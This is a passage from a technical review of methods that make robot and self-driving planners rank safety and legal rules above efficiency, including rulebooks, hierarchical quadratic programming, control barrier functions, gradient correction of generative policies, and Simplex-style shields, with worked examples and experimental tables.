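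Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, who all worked on the 2019 paper, published a general version for autonomous robots in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. According to Iowa State University, the framework can express logical rules, optimisation goals and constraints together, and it finds every optimal action under the ranking instead of just one. Wongpiromsarn says that in the team's tests the algorithms planned efficiently and outperformed standard methods in situations where those methods fail.

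The number of optimal plans can grow exponentially with the size of the map. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore presents an algorithm that finds a smaller set containing an approximation of every optimal plan. The algorithm groups partial routes that end at the same place with similar scores. For each group, it keeps one actual route and the best value any member achieves on each rule. It extends the most promising groups first and drops those already covered, to within a tolerance, by routes found earlier. It ran more than a hundred times faster than existing methods for computing the complete set.

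The approximation weakens the priority order, though. With a tolerance of 10%, a stand-in may be up to 10% worse than the optimal plan on the top rule. If the optimal plan breaks a higher rule to some degree, a stand-in that is within tolerance on that rule may be worse by any amount on the rules below. Suppose two plans both have a collision risk of 10, and only one keeps to the speed limit. The speeding plan is an acceptable stand-in for the lawful one, because its risk is less than 11. The researchers acknowledge that the returned plans don't have to be near-optimal. A robot could rank those plans again under the exact rulebook, but the search might already have dropped the lawful one.

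### What the law fixes and what a manufacturer adds

Leaving some rules incomparable lets different people fill in the rulebook at different times. Slutsky gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to people or property first but does not rank staying in lane against staying away from the kerb. Each manufacturer can then rank those two, as long as both remain below avoiding harm.

Censi and colleagues call such a change a refinement, and allow three operations:

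- A designer can rank two rules that were incomparable.
- Equal rules can become one rule, through a formula that gets worse whenever either of them gets worse.
- A new rule can go in below all the existing ones.

They prove that if one plan is strictly better than another, it remains strictly better after any of these operations. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) also gives each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. The paper adds that designers can refine any rulebook into a single chain, and that a plan optimal under the chain is also optimal under the original rulebook. A manufacturer can therefore plan with its own complete order of rules, while an inspector checks the results against the shorter rulebook set by law.

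Censi and colleagues tested two refinements of a rulebook on a car overtaking a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. When clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. Both behaviours are consistent with the base rulebook, which leaves the two rules unranked.

Leaving efficiency out of the law's base rulebook is a simple way to keep it below safety and traffic rules, because a manufacturer can then add delay only at the very bottom. If the rulebook includes delay but doesn't rank it against the centre-line rule, the manufacturer can put delay above that rule without contradicting the rulebook.

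The same restriction is awkward when a manufacturer discovers a new hazard. A rule against sharp steering on ice, placed above the centre-line rule, could reverse the legal ranking of two plans. Adding it at the bottom is always consistent but would give it almost no influence, so the base rulebook itself would have to change.

### When no plan satisfies every rule

When every plan breaks a hard constraint, the constraint does not distinguish hitting someone at 10 km/h from hitting them at 50 km/h. A rulebook ranks all plans and treats none as infeasible, so the planner takes the highest-ranked plan available, however bad it is.

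In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) apply prioritised rules to a controller that accounts for how the vehicle moves. The software first tries to compute the controls for the whole drive, one short interval after another, with every rule in force. If that fails, it relaxes some of the rules according to their priority and solves the whole sequence again, minimising how far the car breaks the relaxed rules. It repeats this until it finds a solution. With a pedestrian in the lane, the controller would let the car drop below the minimum speed or leave the lane before it allowed a collision. Limits on the vehicle, such as maximum braking, are never relaxed.

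Investigators can use the same procedure to assess a drive afterwards. A recorded trajectory fails if the software can find a controller whose trajectory violates the ranked rules less. For example, a car that crossed the centre line fails if it could have braked in time, but passes if every alternative was worse. This standard is more useful to an investigator than whether the car broke any rule.

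Another option is to involve a person. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a sequence in which an ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every rule, and a second program may then try to repair its plan. The car looks for the plan with the least violation only if both fail. Since that plan breaks a rule on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A remote operator has time to approve a plan for getting round a broken-down van, but not one for a pedestrian a second away. Once a collision is unavoidable, there is no fail-safe manoeuvre to carry out.

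### Putting ranked rules into one number

Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as "the car always stays in its lane". Each condition is either true or false, and it also has a number called robustness, which is negative when a trajectory breaks the condition. Standard robustness measures use either how far the car breaks a rule or how long it does so. If two cars leave the lane by the same distance and only one returns, the distance measure gives them the same score. In one simulation, a planner that used only duration drove the car off the road and didn't bring it back. The researchers' measure combines distance and duration.

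They then sort the violations of each rule into a limited number of levels. Driving 0.5 km/h over the speed limit can share a level with driving 1 km/h over, while 10 km/h over is clearly worse. This keeps tiny differences from taking complete priority, as they otherwise would in a strict order. It also lets the planner pack all the levels into one integer, with a separate block of bits for each rule.

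In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The levels are 0 or 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for lack of progress, and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. The score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the lack-of-progress level, plus the lane level.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the vehicle and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
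| Pass it without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower rules can add at most 27 to the score, less than the 32 that a collision adds. The score is a weighted sum with weights large enough to keep the rules in priority order, and a longer route or a bigger delay can't change that order because each rule has a maximum level.

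For realistic traffic, the researchers ranked 12 rules. Those on the vehicle's physical limits and collisions came first, followed by rules on matters such as ambulances, following distances, lanes, right of way and speed limits. Comfort and arriving on schedule came last. In a simulated left turn at a busy junction, the car moved right to let an ambulance past, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

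Across 1,750 simulated scenarios, the packed score took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving the rules one after another. The sequential method also failed in 51.3% of scenarios. It discards any sampled trajectory that doesn't match the best level already found for each higher rule, and often none remained. A suitable trajectory existed in those cases, because the one that set the earlier levels meets the condition. When both methods returned a plan, the plans were nearly identical in quality. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), which also replaces the sequence with a single combined objective, found better plans than the sequential method in 13 of 15 variants of a simulated cut-in.

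Halder and colleagues' planner still takes 0.38 seconds, while the simulated car replanned every 0.2 seconds, so the planner would need to run about twice as fast to keep up on a road. They criticise ordinary weighted sums, but their experiments compare only ways of solving the ranked problem, so they don't show how much worse a planner using a carefully tuned weighted sum would drive.

With levels, a planner can also break a higher-ranked rule more in order to do better on a lower-ranked one, provided that the higher-ranked violation stays within its level. In a small test with eight ranked conditions, the planner broke the second condition more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Finer levels reduced the error.

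In the traffic experiments, the collision rule had only two levels, collision or no collision. A yes-or-no score at the top of a ranking is adequate only while at least one plan satisfies it. If every available plan ends in a collision, they all tie on that rule and the rules below decide, possibly all the way down to the schedule. The collision rule then does not favor a gentle impact over a severe one. More levels would fix this, and the researchers note that other choices are possible.

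### Counting stops

A robot arm on a bench can often avoid breaking a rule by standing still. The evaluation of *CSymPlan*, in which the arm executes only certified movements, shows how often this happened in 150 simulated trials with shelves, mazes and moving obstacles. It also compares several other methods on the same kinds of task.

| Method | Reached the goal | Stopped or ran out of time | Safety violation |
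|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of movement | 91% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Safety filter, which makes the smallest correction that keeps a command safe | 83% | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Path planner followed by a separate tracking controller | 74% | 16.7% | 9.3% |

CSymPlan stopped in 2% of trials with shelves and 10% of trials with moving obstacles. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and stopped in the other three, with no violations. One stop came after a new obstacle map left no certified action. The other two were in a maze with moving walls, where the arm had drifted from the position its commands assumed or the software found no certified way to continue.

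The researchers also report a "safe resolution" rate, which counts both successes and stops and was 100% for CSymPlan. An arm that never moved could also score 100%, so the rate is only informative alongside the success rate. The formal guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the software fails to find a certified action. The arm then holds its position, but a moving wall may still reach it. No wall reached a stopped arm in these trials, but three stops on hardware are too few to establish how safe stopping is.

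### When stopping is the dangerous plan

The planner should give stopping its own safety and regulatory scores and compare it with the other candidates, instead of treating it as a safe default. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, a warehouse robot that stops in the emergency-exit corridor blocks the way out, and a drone that hovers while it waits for a better option uses up its battery.

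A less obvious case is the "freezing robot problem", which Trautman and Krause described in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements. A natural explanation is that predictions of where people will walk become less certain the further ahead they reach, until the possible positions cover all the free space. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person separately would not be enough, because people in crowds make room for one another. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed will miss a gap that would open as the robot approached. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly.

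In later trials in a university cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner without such a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as theirs. Excessive caution about each person can therefore make a robot less safe as well as slower. But a robot that expects cooperation relies on people to step aside. Someone looking at a phone may not do so, and the robot will already have moved towards the gap it expected.

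A robot that follows a rulebook can still freeze. If progress ranks last and standing still breaks no safety or traffic rule, the robot will stand still whenever moving would break one. The two driving papers avoid this by ranking progress higher. Halder and colleagues rank getting past the broken-down vehicle above staying in lane. Censi and colleagues, in their overtaking example, rank avoiding being blocked above both lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle, and rank path length last.

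Both papers distinguish reaching the destination from reaching it quickly, and rank only speed below the safety and legal rules. The car can then break a traffic rule to make progress or, in the overtaking example, accept a smaller safety margin. A designer who doesn't allow this has to accept that the car will wait behind the broken-down vehicle until somebody moves it. If the traffic code already allows drivers to cross the line to pass an obstruction, the designer can write that exception into the lane rule, so that passing no longer counts as a violation.

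### The dispute over the ranking

One objection is that a rulebook only moves the difficult decisions into the ranking. An experiment by Censi and colleagues supports this. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by expected impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

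The second rulebook accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues write that every priority is open for discussion except putting human safety at the top, but "safety first" doesn't settle this choice because it is a choice within collision safety. They argue that engineers should not make such decisions, and that national and global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate.

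The dispute is also partly about how each rule measures a violation. Suppose one plan exceeds a speed limit by 1 km/h for ten seconds and another exceeds it by 20 km/h for two. If the rule counts seconds over the limit, the second plan is better, with a violation score of 2 against 10. If it multiplies those seconds by the largest excess, an alternative that Censi and colleagues offer, the first plan is better, with a score of 10 against 40. Two manufacturers could follow the same legal ranking of rules and still choose opposite plans, unless the law also specifies the measure.

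The objection is correct that a ranking doesn't resolve disagreements about values. But choosing the weights in a weighted sum requires the same judgments, and a regulator can't tell from a number such as 20 per broken rule which violations the planner would accept to save time. A regulator can read a ranking that puts fault above impact speed, object to it and test whether the car follows it. This advantage is greatest when the published rulebook includes the violation measures and any weights within a rank. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change the car's behaviour by altering them while keeping the agreed order.

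## Letting efficiency act only where safety is unaffected

A rulebook ranks complete plans, but a robot that is already moving has to decide how to change its current motion, and one change can affect several objectives at once. Suppose a warehouse robot could save two seconds by shifting its path forwards and to the left, and only the leftward part brings it closer to a worker. Several methods keep the harmless part of such a change and remove the rest.

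### Spare joints

The idea comes from the control of robot arms. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a robot's hand, but many arms have seven joints, so they can change posture while the hand stays still, as a person can raise an elbow without moving the cup they are holding. In *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Escande, Mansard and Wieber credit Liégeois with first drawing attention to this spare freedom in 1977, and Siciliano and Slotine with extending the method to any number of ranked tasks in 1991.

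For small movements, a matrix J, the Jacobian, converts joint velocities q̇ into the hand's velocity ẋ, so ẋ = Jq̇. Its pseudo-inverse J⁺ works in the other direction and gives the smallest joint velocities that produce the desired hand velocity. The controller then adds a secondary request z, such as a more economical posture, after multiplying it by a projector:

q̇ = J⁺ẋ + (I − J⁺J)z.

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Since JJ⁺J = J, multiplying the projector by J gives zero, so z has no effect on the hand.

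Suppose the hand rises at a rate equal to the sum of two joint speeds. Then J is (1, 1), and the projector subtracts the average of the two requested speeds from each. If the joint speeds requested to save energy are 3 and 1, they would raise the hand at a rate of 4. The projector changes them to 1 and −1, which sum to zero and so don't affect how fast the hand rises.

*ToMPC* (2026) uses this projector for safe manipulation with a redundant arm. A lower task gets only the freedom that the higher tasks leave, so adding one is useless once they occupy every degree of freedom, as *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (2025) notes. On torque-controlled arms, the projector also has to account for the arm's moving mass, which can disturb the hand even when it should stay still based on geometry alone. In *An Overview of Null Space Projections for Redundant,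 Torque Controlled Robots*, Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer (2015) found infinitely many projectors that do so.

The method protects whichever task the designer ranks first. If the hand's movement ranks first and obstacle avoidance second, the arm avoids obstacles only when it has joints to spare. Ranking avoidance first makes the projector hold the arm's distance from an obstacle, such as a wall, exactly constant, so the arm loses a direction of movement even when the wall is two metres away.

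### Limits instead of fixed values

Hierarchical quadratic programming allows inequalities, such as "stay at least 20 centimetres from the wall", at any rank. Each rank k has a set of conditions Aₖx ≤ bₖ + wₖ, where x is the command and the slack wₖ measures how far the command breaks them. Escande and colleagues show that minimising the slacks in order of rank gives a lexicographic order over the violations. Their solver handles all the ranks as one problem and is fast enough to control a humanoid robot's whole body.

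The solver does not violate a higher-ranked condition to satisfy a lower-ranked one, but it does trade off conditions that share a rank. Suppose a person ahead requires a speed of at most 0.3 metres per second, a vehicle behind requires at least 0.5, and both conditions have the same rank. The solver minimises the sum of the squared violations, so it chooses 0.4 and breaks both. If hitting the person is worse than being hit by the vehicle, the condition that protects the person needs its own, higher rank.

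Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, applied the approach to a real arm that a person moves by a handle, as a patient might during rehabilitation. In their example, collision avoidance and the limits on joint position, speed and torque are strict. Below those come three ranked tasks:

1. Preserve the intended feel of the handle.
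2. Limit the arm's kinetic energy.
3. Preserve the intended posture of the rest of the arm.

The arm may therefore exceed its energy limit to keep the handle feeling right, even though Luo and colleagues class that limit as a safety task. They chose this order because the right limit is uncertain and a brief excess may be tolerable, whereas a collision can do immediate damage. A designer who disagrees can swap the first two tasks. The solver enforces either order equally strictly, so an inspector can't tell from the word "hierarchical" whether a controller ranks every safety task above performance.

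### A hard condition and a soft one

A control barrier function h measures how far the robot is inside its safe states. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use it to restrict the robot's controls from moment to moment. A common form of the condition is

ḣ ≥ −γh,

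where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside and always meets the condition never leaves.

Their main example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which tries to hold a chosen speed and has to keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If D is the gap in metres and v the car's speed, h = D − 1.8v. The performance measure V is the squared difference between the car's speed and the chosen speed. At each moment, the program chooses a wheel force and a slack δ that minimise control effort plus a penalty on δ², subject to

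V̇ ≤ −cV + δ and ḣ ≥ −γh.

The first condition requires the car to approach its chosen speed at a rate set by c. Only this condition contains the slack, so the slack lets the car give up progress towards that speed but does not let it shorten the gap.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a vehicle moving at a steady 10, and γ is 1 per second. The car's acceleration a must then satisfy −10 − 1.8a ≥ −h.

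| Gap (m) | h | Acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 114 | up to 57.8, so no practical restriction |
| 46 | 10 | up to 0 |
| 36 | 0 | −5.6 or less |

In a simulation by Ames and colleagues, the car started 150 metres behind another vehicle, reached its chosen speed when it could and otherwise settled to that vehicle's speed. It also broke the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because that version of the program did not limit the force at the wheels. A real car on a wet road may not be able to brake at 5.6 m/s². The researchers therefore built further barrier functions that account for limits on force, which makes the car start braking earlier. Doing this in general, for systems whose controls affect h less directly, was still an open problem when they wrote.

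A barrier function keeps safety at or above a limit, not at its best value. The car may use up nearly all of a 150-metre gap as long as it stops closing the gap at the limit. The constrained formulation with a fixed threshold is similar in this respect, whereas the arm's projector allows no change in the task it protects.

### Safe but stuck

Removing the dangerous part of a movement sometimes leaves no movement at all. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal directly behind a round pillar stops at the edge of the safe region, because its whole intended movement there points into the pillar and the program removes all of it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that such resting points can be stable even in simple systems, in which case a robot nudged slightly away drifts back.

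The robot's shape creates more ways for it to get stuck. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a square robot that stalls beside a wide obstacle with its goal on the far side. The researchers also found a deadlock that their earlier work had missed because it underestimated how much turning changes the robot's distance from an obstacle.

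Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots controlled by a single network that turns images and instructions into movements. An existing safety layer, AEGIS, replaces each unsafe movement with the nearest one that meets a barrier condition. This can push the arm into positions the network rarely saw in training, and the robot may then fail to return to its task. Their method adds a route with three waypoints, which mark where the arm enters the detour, leaves it and rejoins its original path. The optimization treats the route as a preference and keeps the barrier condition as a hard constraint.

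SafeLIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles. On these tasks, the route raised the share of trials in which the arm completed the task without a collision from 47.2% to 49.7%, and the average trial took about 8% more steps. The share of collision-free completions rose from 41% to 55% on one of the four groups of tasks but fell from 74% to 68% on another.

About 31% of trials still involved a collision because the constraint was "hard" only within the program's own model, which represents each obstacle as an enlarged ellipsoid and may not cover every contact that can occur in the scene. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier conditions while the network is generating a movement rather than afterwards. It reports 82.8% of trials without a collision on the same benchmark, which is better than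 correcting single actions but still far from a guarantee.

### Correcting a path while the robot generates it

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) applies the same principle to whole paths. The robots use pretrained networks that refine random noise step by step into a set of possible paths. The method leaves the networks unchanged and edits the paths they produce.

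Let g be the higher-priority cost of a path and f the lower-priority one. The gradient of each, written ∇g and ∇f, points in the direction in which that cost rises fastest. A step of size η in the direction −d changes g by approximately −η⟨∇g, d⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). Jia and How look for the d closest to ∇f, which would reduce f fastest, that also satisfies

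⟨∇g, d⟩ ≥ φ.

The number φ, which is never negative, sets how fast g has to fall. If d = ∇f already meets the condition, no correction is necessary. Otherwise the closest d lies on the boundary and differs from ∇f only along ∇g, so d = ∇f + λ∇g. Substituting this into ⟨∇g, d⟩ = φ gives the multiplier:

λ = max( (φ − ⟨∇f, ∇g⟩) / ‖∇g‖², 0 ).

For a waypoint with two coordinates, let g be a safety cost and f an efficiency cost such as travel time. Suppose ∇g = (1, 0), ∇f = (−3, 4) and φ = 0, so g may stay level but not rise. The inner product of the gradients is −3, so moving in the direction that reduces f fastest also increases g. The multiplier is (0 + 3)/1 = 3, and the corrected direction is (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4).

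| Direction d | Change in safety cost | Change in efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, (−3, 4) | +3η | −25η |
| Corrected with φ = 0, (0, 4) | 0 | −16η |
| Corrected with φ = 2, (2, 4) | −2η | −10η |

The correction with φ = 0 keeps 16 of the 25 units of efficiency improvement and adds no danger to first order. The arm's projector would give the same correction with J = (1, 0). The two methods differ when the objectives agree. If ∇f were (3, 4), saving time would also reduce danger. The projector would still remove the 3, while Jia and How's rule would keep it.

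"To first order" means that the calculation treats the safety cost as having a constant slope. Suppose the cost near the waypoint is x + y² plus a constant, which has the gradient (1, 0) at the starting point (0, 0). A corrected step with η = 0.1 moves the waypoint to y = −0.4 and raises the cost by 0.16. With η = 0.01, the cost rises by only 0.0016. The error shrinks faster than the step but doesn't disappear entirely.

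The rule for φ comes from *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent* (Gong, Liu and Liu, 2021). In Jia and How's version, φ is the smaller of αg and β‖∇g‖², where α and β are positive constants. A dangerous path therefore has to improve quickly, but no faster than the local slope allows. Gong and colleagues caution that if the main cost has several local minima, the method may settle in one that isn't the lowest and optimise the secondary cost there.

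### Choosing among the corrected paths

After the corrections, the robot still has several paths to choose from. Choosing by a weighted sum could undo the priority order by letting good progress make up for poor feasibility, so Jia and How filter the paths in stages. In their delivery experiment, the robot keeps the paths whose feasibility cost is within 0.1 of the lowest. From those it keeps the paths within 0.05 of the best preference cost, and then the ones within 1.5 metres of the best progress towards the goal. The network's estimate of quality breaks any remaining tie.

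Standing still would often score well on feasibility, just as a parked robot would come first in a strict ranking by collision risk. The method can therefore drop stationary paths before filtering. For a similar reason, the edits in the delivery experiment move a path only sideways, so it cannot lower its cost by retreating.

### Sixty deliveries

Jia and How tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot making 60 door-to-door trips of 9 to 66 metres. The first objective was to stay on ground the robot could physically cross, with steps of 10 centimetres or more counted as high risk. The second was a user preference for staying off lawns, and the third was progress. Every trip had a usable route entirely on pavement, but the straight line crossed a lawn on 55 trips and met a high step on 43.

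Each method ran three times. The weighted sum was tuned separately on seven trips with 12 settings, and the best three settings went on to the full test. "Filter only" applies the staged selection to the network's original paths. "Stuck at a step" counts failed trips that ended with a high step under the robot.

| Method | Trips completed, of 60 | Stuck at a step | Metres on lawn per trip | Metres driven per trip |
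|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 44.3 | 12.0 | 9.24 | 27.2 |
| Filter only | 48.0 | 9.0 | 7.01 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sum, three settings | 49.7–51.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 6.34–6.84 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 36.9 |

The priority order did better than every weighted setting on both the higher objective and the preference. The filter alone helped much less, since it can only choose among paths the network proposes. Robots using the priority order drove about 9 metres more per trip, although some of the extra distance may come from finishing trips on which the other robots got stuck.

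The experiment is weaker evidence about safety and speed than about priority orders in general. Its top objective concerns whether the robot can climb a kerb, not whether it might hurt someone. Progress affects only the final choice among paths, not the corrections. But keeping off the grass resembles a site rule, and the robot gave it priority over distance.

In a smaller test, a two-dimensional toy problem, Jia and How ranked avoiding walls first, avoiding lawn second and path length last. Two-thirds of the network's original paths entered a wall by more than a centimetre. With the priority order, none of 200 did, and the average path was only about 2% longer than the shortest safe one. Of the 20 weighted sums tested as an alternative, five avoided all wall collisions. The best of these, with weights of 30 on walls and 3 on lawn, performed about as well as the priority order. Raising the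 lawn weight to 10 sent 189 of 200 paths into a wall.

### When a tuned weight does just as well

On LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms, the advantage disappeared. The arm had to carry objects without hitting anything, and preferably without passing close to certain other items. It succeeded in 81% of trials with the priority order and 78% with a tuned weight, a difference within the variation between runs, and both methods were equally good at keeping the arm away from those items. Jia and How expected this because the tasks are short and their costs vary less between trials than lawn cost does between deliveries.

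They then measured how much tuning each method needs on a task from the D3IL benchmark, in which an arm steers a rod between six cylinders and fails if it touches one. The higher-priority cost penalised closeness to the cylinders, and the preference was for a particular route.

| Setting (α or fixed weight) | Priority order, success | Weighted sum, success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 45% |
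| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 100% | 90% |

The priority order worked at every value of α tested from 0.1 upwards, while the weighted sum reached 100% only at a weight of 1. The two parameters measure different things, so the widths of their working ranges aren't strictly comparable. The β term also caps φ once α is large, and this test varied only α. Still, a designer who knows only the order of the objectives is more likely to find a working value for α than for a weight.

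With α at zero, the correction cancels any first-order increase in the higher-priority cost but doesn't require a decrease, as in the worked example with φ = 0. A quarter of the trials failed at this setting, while requiring the cost to fall brought success to 100%. This whole family of methods is built on the idea that the preference should leave safety unaffected at each step, and on this task that wasn't enough. With α at 0.25, success stayed at 100% for step sizes of 8 and 16 but dropped to 75% at 32, as one would expect from a guarantee limited to small steps.

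### Where the slope gives no warning

All of these corrections need a cost that changes smoothly as the path moves, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't provide. Jia and How create a smooth cost for the lawn by starting it 35 centimetres (half the robot's width) from the edge and raising it gradually. A designer could treat the warehouse's emergency corridor the same way. But if the cost is the same everywhere inside the corridor, its gradient there is zero, so the correction can't push out a path that runs down the middle. Where ∇g is zero, Jia and How also set the multiplier to zero, so the lower objective acts without correction. Other rules, such as "get permission before entering", don't naturally translate into a smooth cost and suit a check that accepts or rejects the whole plan.

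The cost must also reflect the robot's actual motion. On LIBERO, the summed commands predicted that the hand would travel 315 millimetres, but it moved only 98. Without a correction, the steering would have avoided obstacles along a path the arm would not follow. Scaling the commands to match recorded movements reduced the typical error to 19 millimetres, and the researchers widened the safety margins to allow for the remaining error.

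Even an accurate cost can lead to a bad route if it covers only the next stretch of ground. Twelve of the 180 delivery runs with the priority order failed. Three failed because of simulator faults, and six because the goal was behind the robot, a direction the network couldn't represent. In the other three, the steering moved the robot into an area that was easy to cross but was a dead end. The only way to the goal was back over the pavement, which the robot couldn't climb onto from where it stood.

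Jia and How conclude that local steering needs guidance that looks further ahead. If plan B cuts through the warehouse aisle and plan D goes round the back, steering can move B a little further from the people working in the aisle, but small corrections won't turn it into D. The task planner still has to compare the two routes, with safety ranked above time, before the robot sets off.

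## Vetoes that stand outside the planner

Priority orders, rulebooks and path corrections all depend on the planner applying them correctly. A planner with a programming error, or with a neural network that behaves oddly in an unfamiliar building, can unintentionally put speed ahead of safety. Engineers have long dealt with this by using two components. One proposes actions and can be as complicated as its designers like. The other is much simpler and can only refuse those actions, after which the machine falls back on behaviour that engineers have already checked.

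### A trusted controller in reserve

The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module monitors the machine and switches to a simpler, thoroughly verified controller when necessary. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Boeing designed the normal flight controller for the 777 and based the backup on the proven control laws of the older 747.

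The module has to switch while the reserve controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second, the reserve controller brakes at 1 m/s², and the module checks ten times a second. Stopping takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres, and the robot may cover another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the module must switch 2.2 metres from an obstacle. If the reserve controller could brake twice as hard, the distance would fall to 1.2 metres. The fast controller is unrestricted until the switch, so a reserve controller that brakes harder lets it run closer to obstacles.

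Aviation engineers call this pattern runtime assurance. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes it for unmanned aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way. A system on American F-16 fighters applies the same idea to human pilots. It continually calculates whether an automatic recovery, rolling upright and pulling up, would still clear the ground, and takes over only when the last chance to recover is about to pass. Its developers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. They put not impeding the pilot above preventing a crash because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying.

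### Shields built from rules

A shield does a similar job for rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate one automatically from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. Suppose the warehouse lifts its ban on the emergency corridor but requires robots to be out within two steps of a fire alarm:

G(alarm → XX ¬corridor).

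G means "always", each X means "at the next step", and ¬ means "not". The corridor is five cells long and open at both ends, and the robot moves one cell per step.

The software treats the problem as a game against an opponent that can sound the alarm at any moment, and works backwards from the states in which the robot has broken the rule. The robot needs three steps to get out from the middle cell and one or two from the other four, so it would break the rule if the alarm sounded while it was in the middle. The shield therefore blocks any step into the middle cell, although being there breaks no rule and the alarm may never sound. The robot can wait near either end but can't use the corridor as a short cut. If the rule allowed three steps, the shield would let the robot through.

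A shield can give the planner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it. Its guarantee depends on how accurate its model is. If the wheels sometimes slip and the robot needs two attempts to leave a cell, the second cell is no longer safe either.

### Scoring first and shielding second

A shield that returns several permitted actions leaves something else to choose among them. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, published in August 2026, a learned score makes that choice. Each decision has five steps:

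1. A network trained on demonstrations, an optimiser and a library of ready-made skills together propose 16 candidates, each a sequence of movements lasting up to two seconds.
2. A learned model predicts the results of each candidate. It estimates progress on the task, the probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failure, and its own uncertainty.
3. A weighted sum turns these estimates, plus a cost for jerky or wasteful movement, into one score per candidate.
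4. The shield runs eight checks on each candidate and returns those that pass them all.
5. The robot starts the best-scoring permitted candidate, carries out only the first part, and then decides again.

The checks cover collisions along the whole path, joint limits, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, contact between the robot's own parts, and forbidden areas. The robot must also still be able to make a certified stop after executing the next part of the path, which is the Simplex condition again. If no candidate passes, the robot stops, and if necessary backs up, searches more widely or calls a person.

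The score still lets progress offset danger. In the experiments, collision probability had a weight of 0.5. Suppose progress has a weight of 1, and ignore the other terms.

| Candidate | Progress | Collision probability | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.01 | −0.695 |

If both pass the shield, the robot executes the fast one, which has twenty times the other's estimated collision risk. Safety therefore takes precedence over speed only in matters that the eight checks cover. These would include the warehouse's corridor ban, because the corridor is a forbidden area.

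A heavier weight on collisions would reverse the result in this example, but it would not replace the shield. If the learned model wrongly predicts a collision probability of zero, any weight multiplied by it is still zero. The shield contains no learned parts, so retraining the model can't change what the shield permits. The shield also takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, compared with a median of 590 milliseconds for the whole decision. When the ranking arrives late, the robot continues with only the proposals and the shield.

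The researchers ran each version 600 times on long simulated manipulation tasks.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
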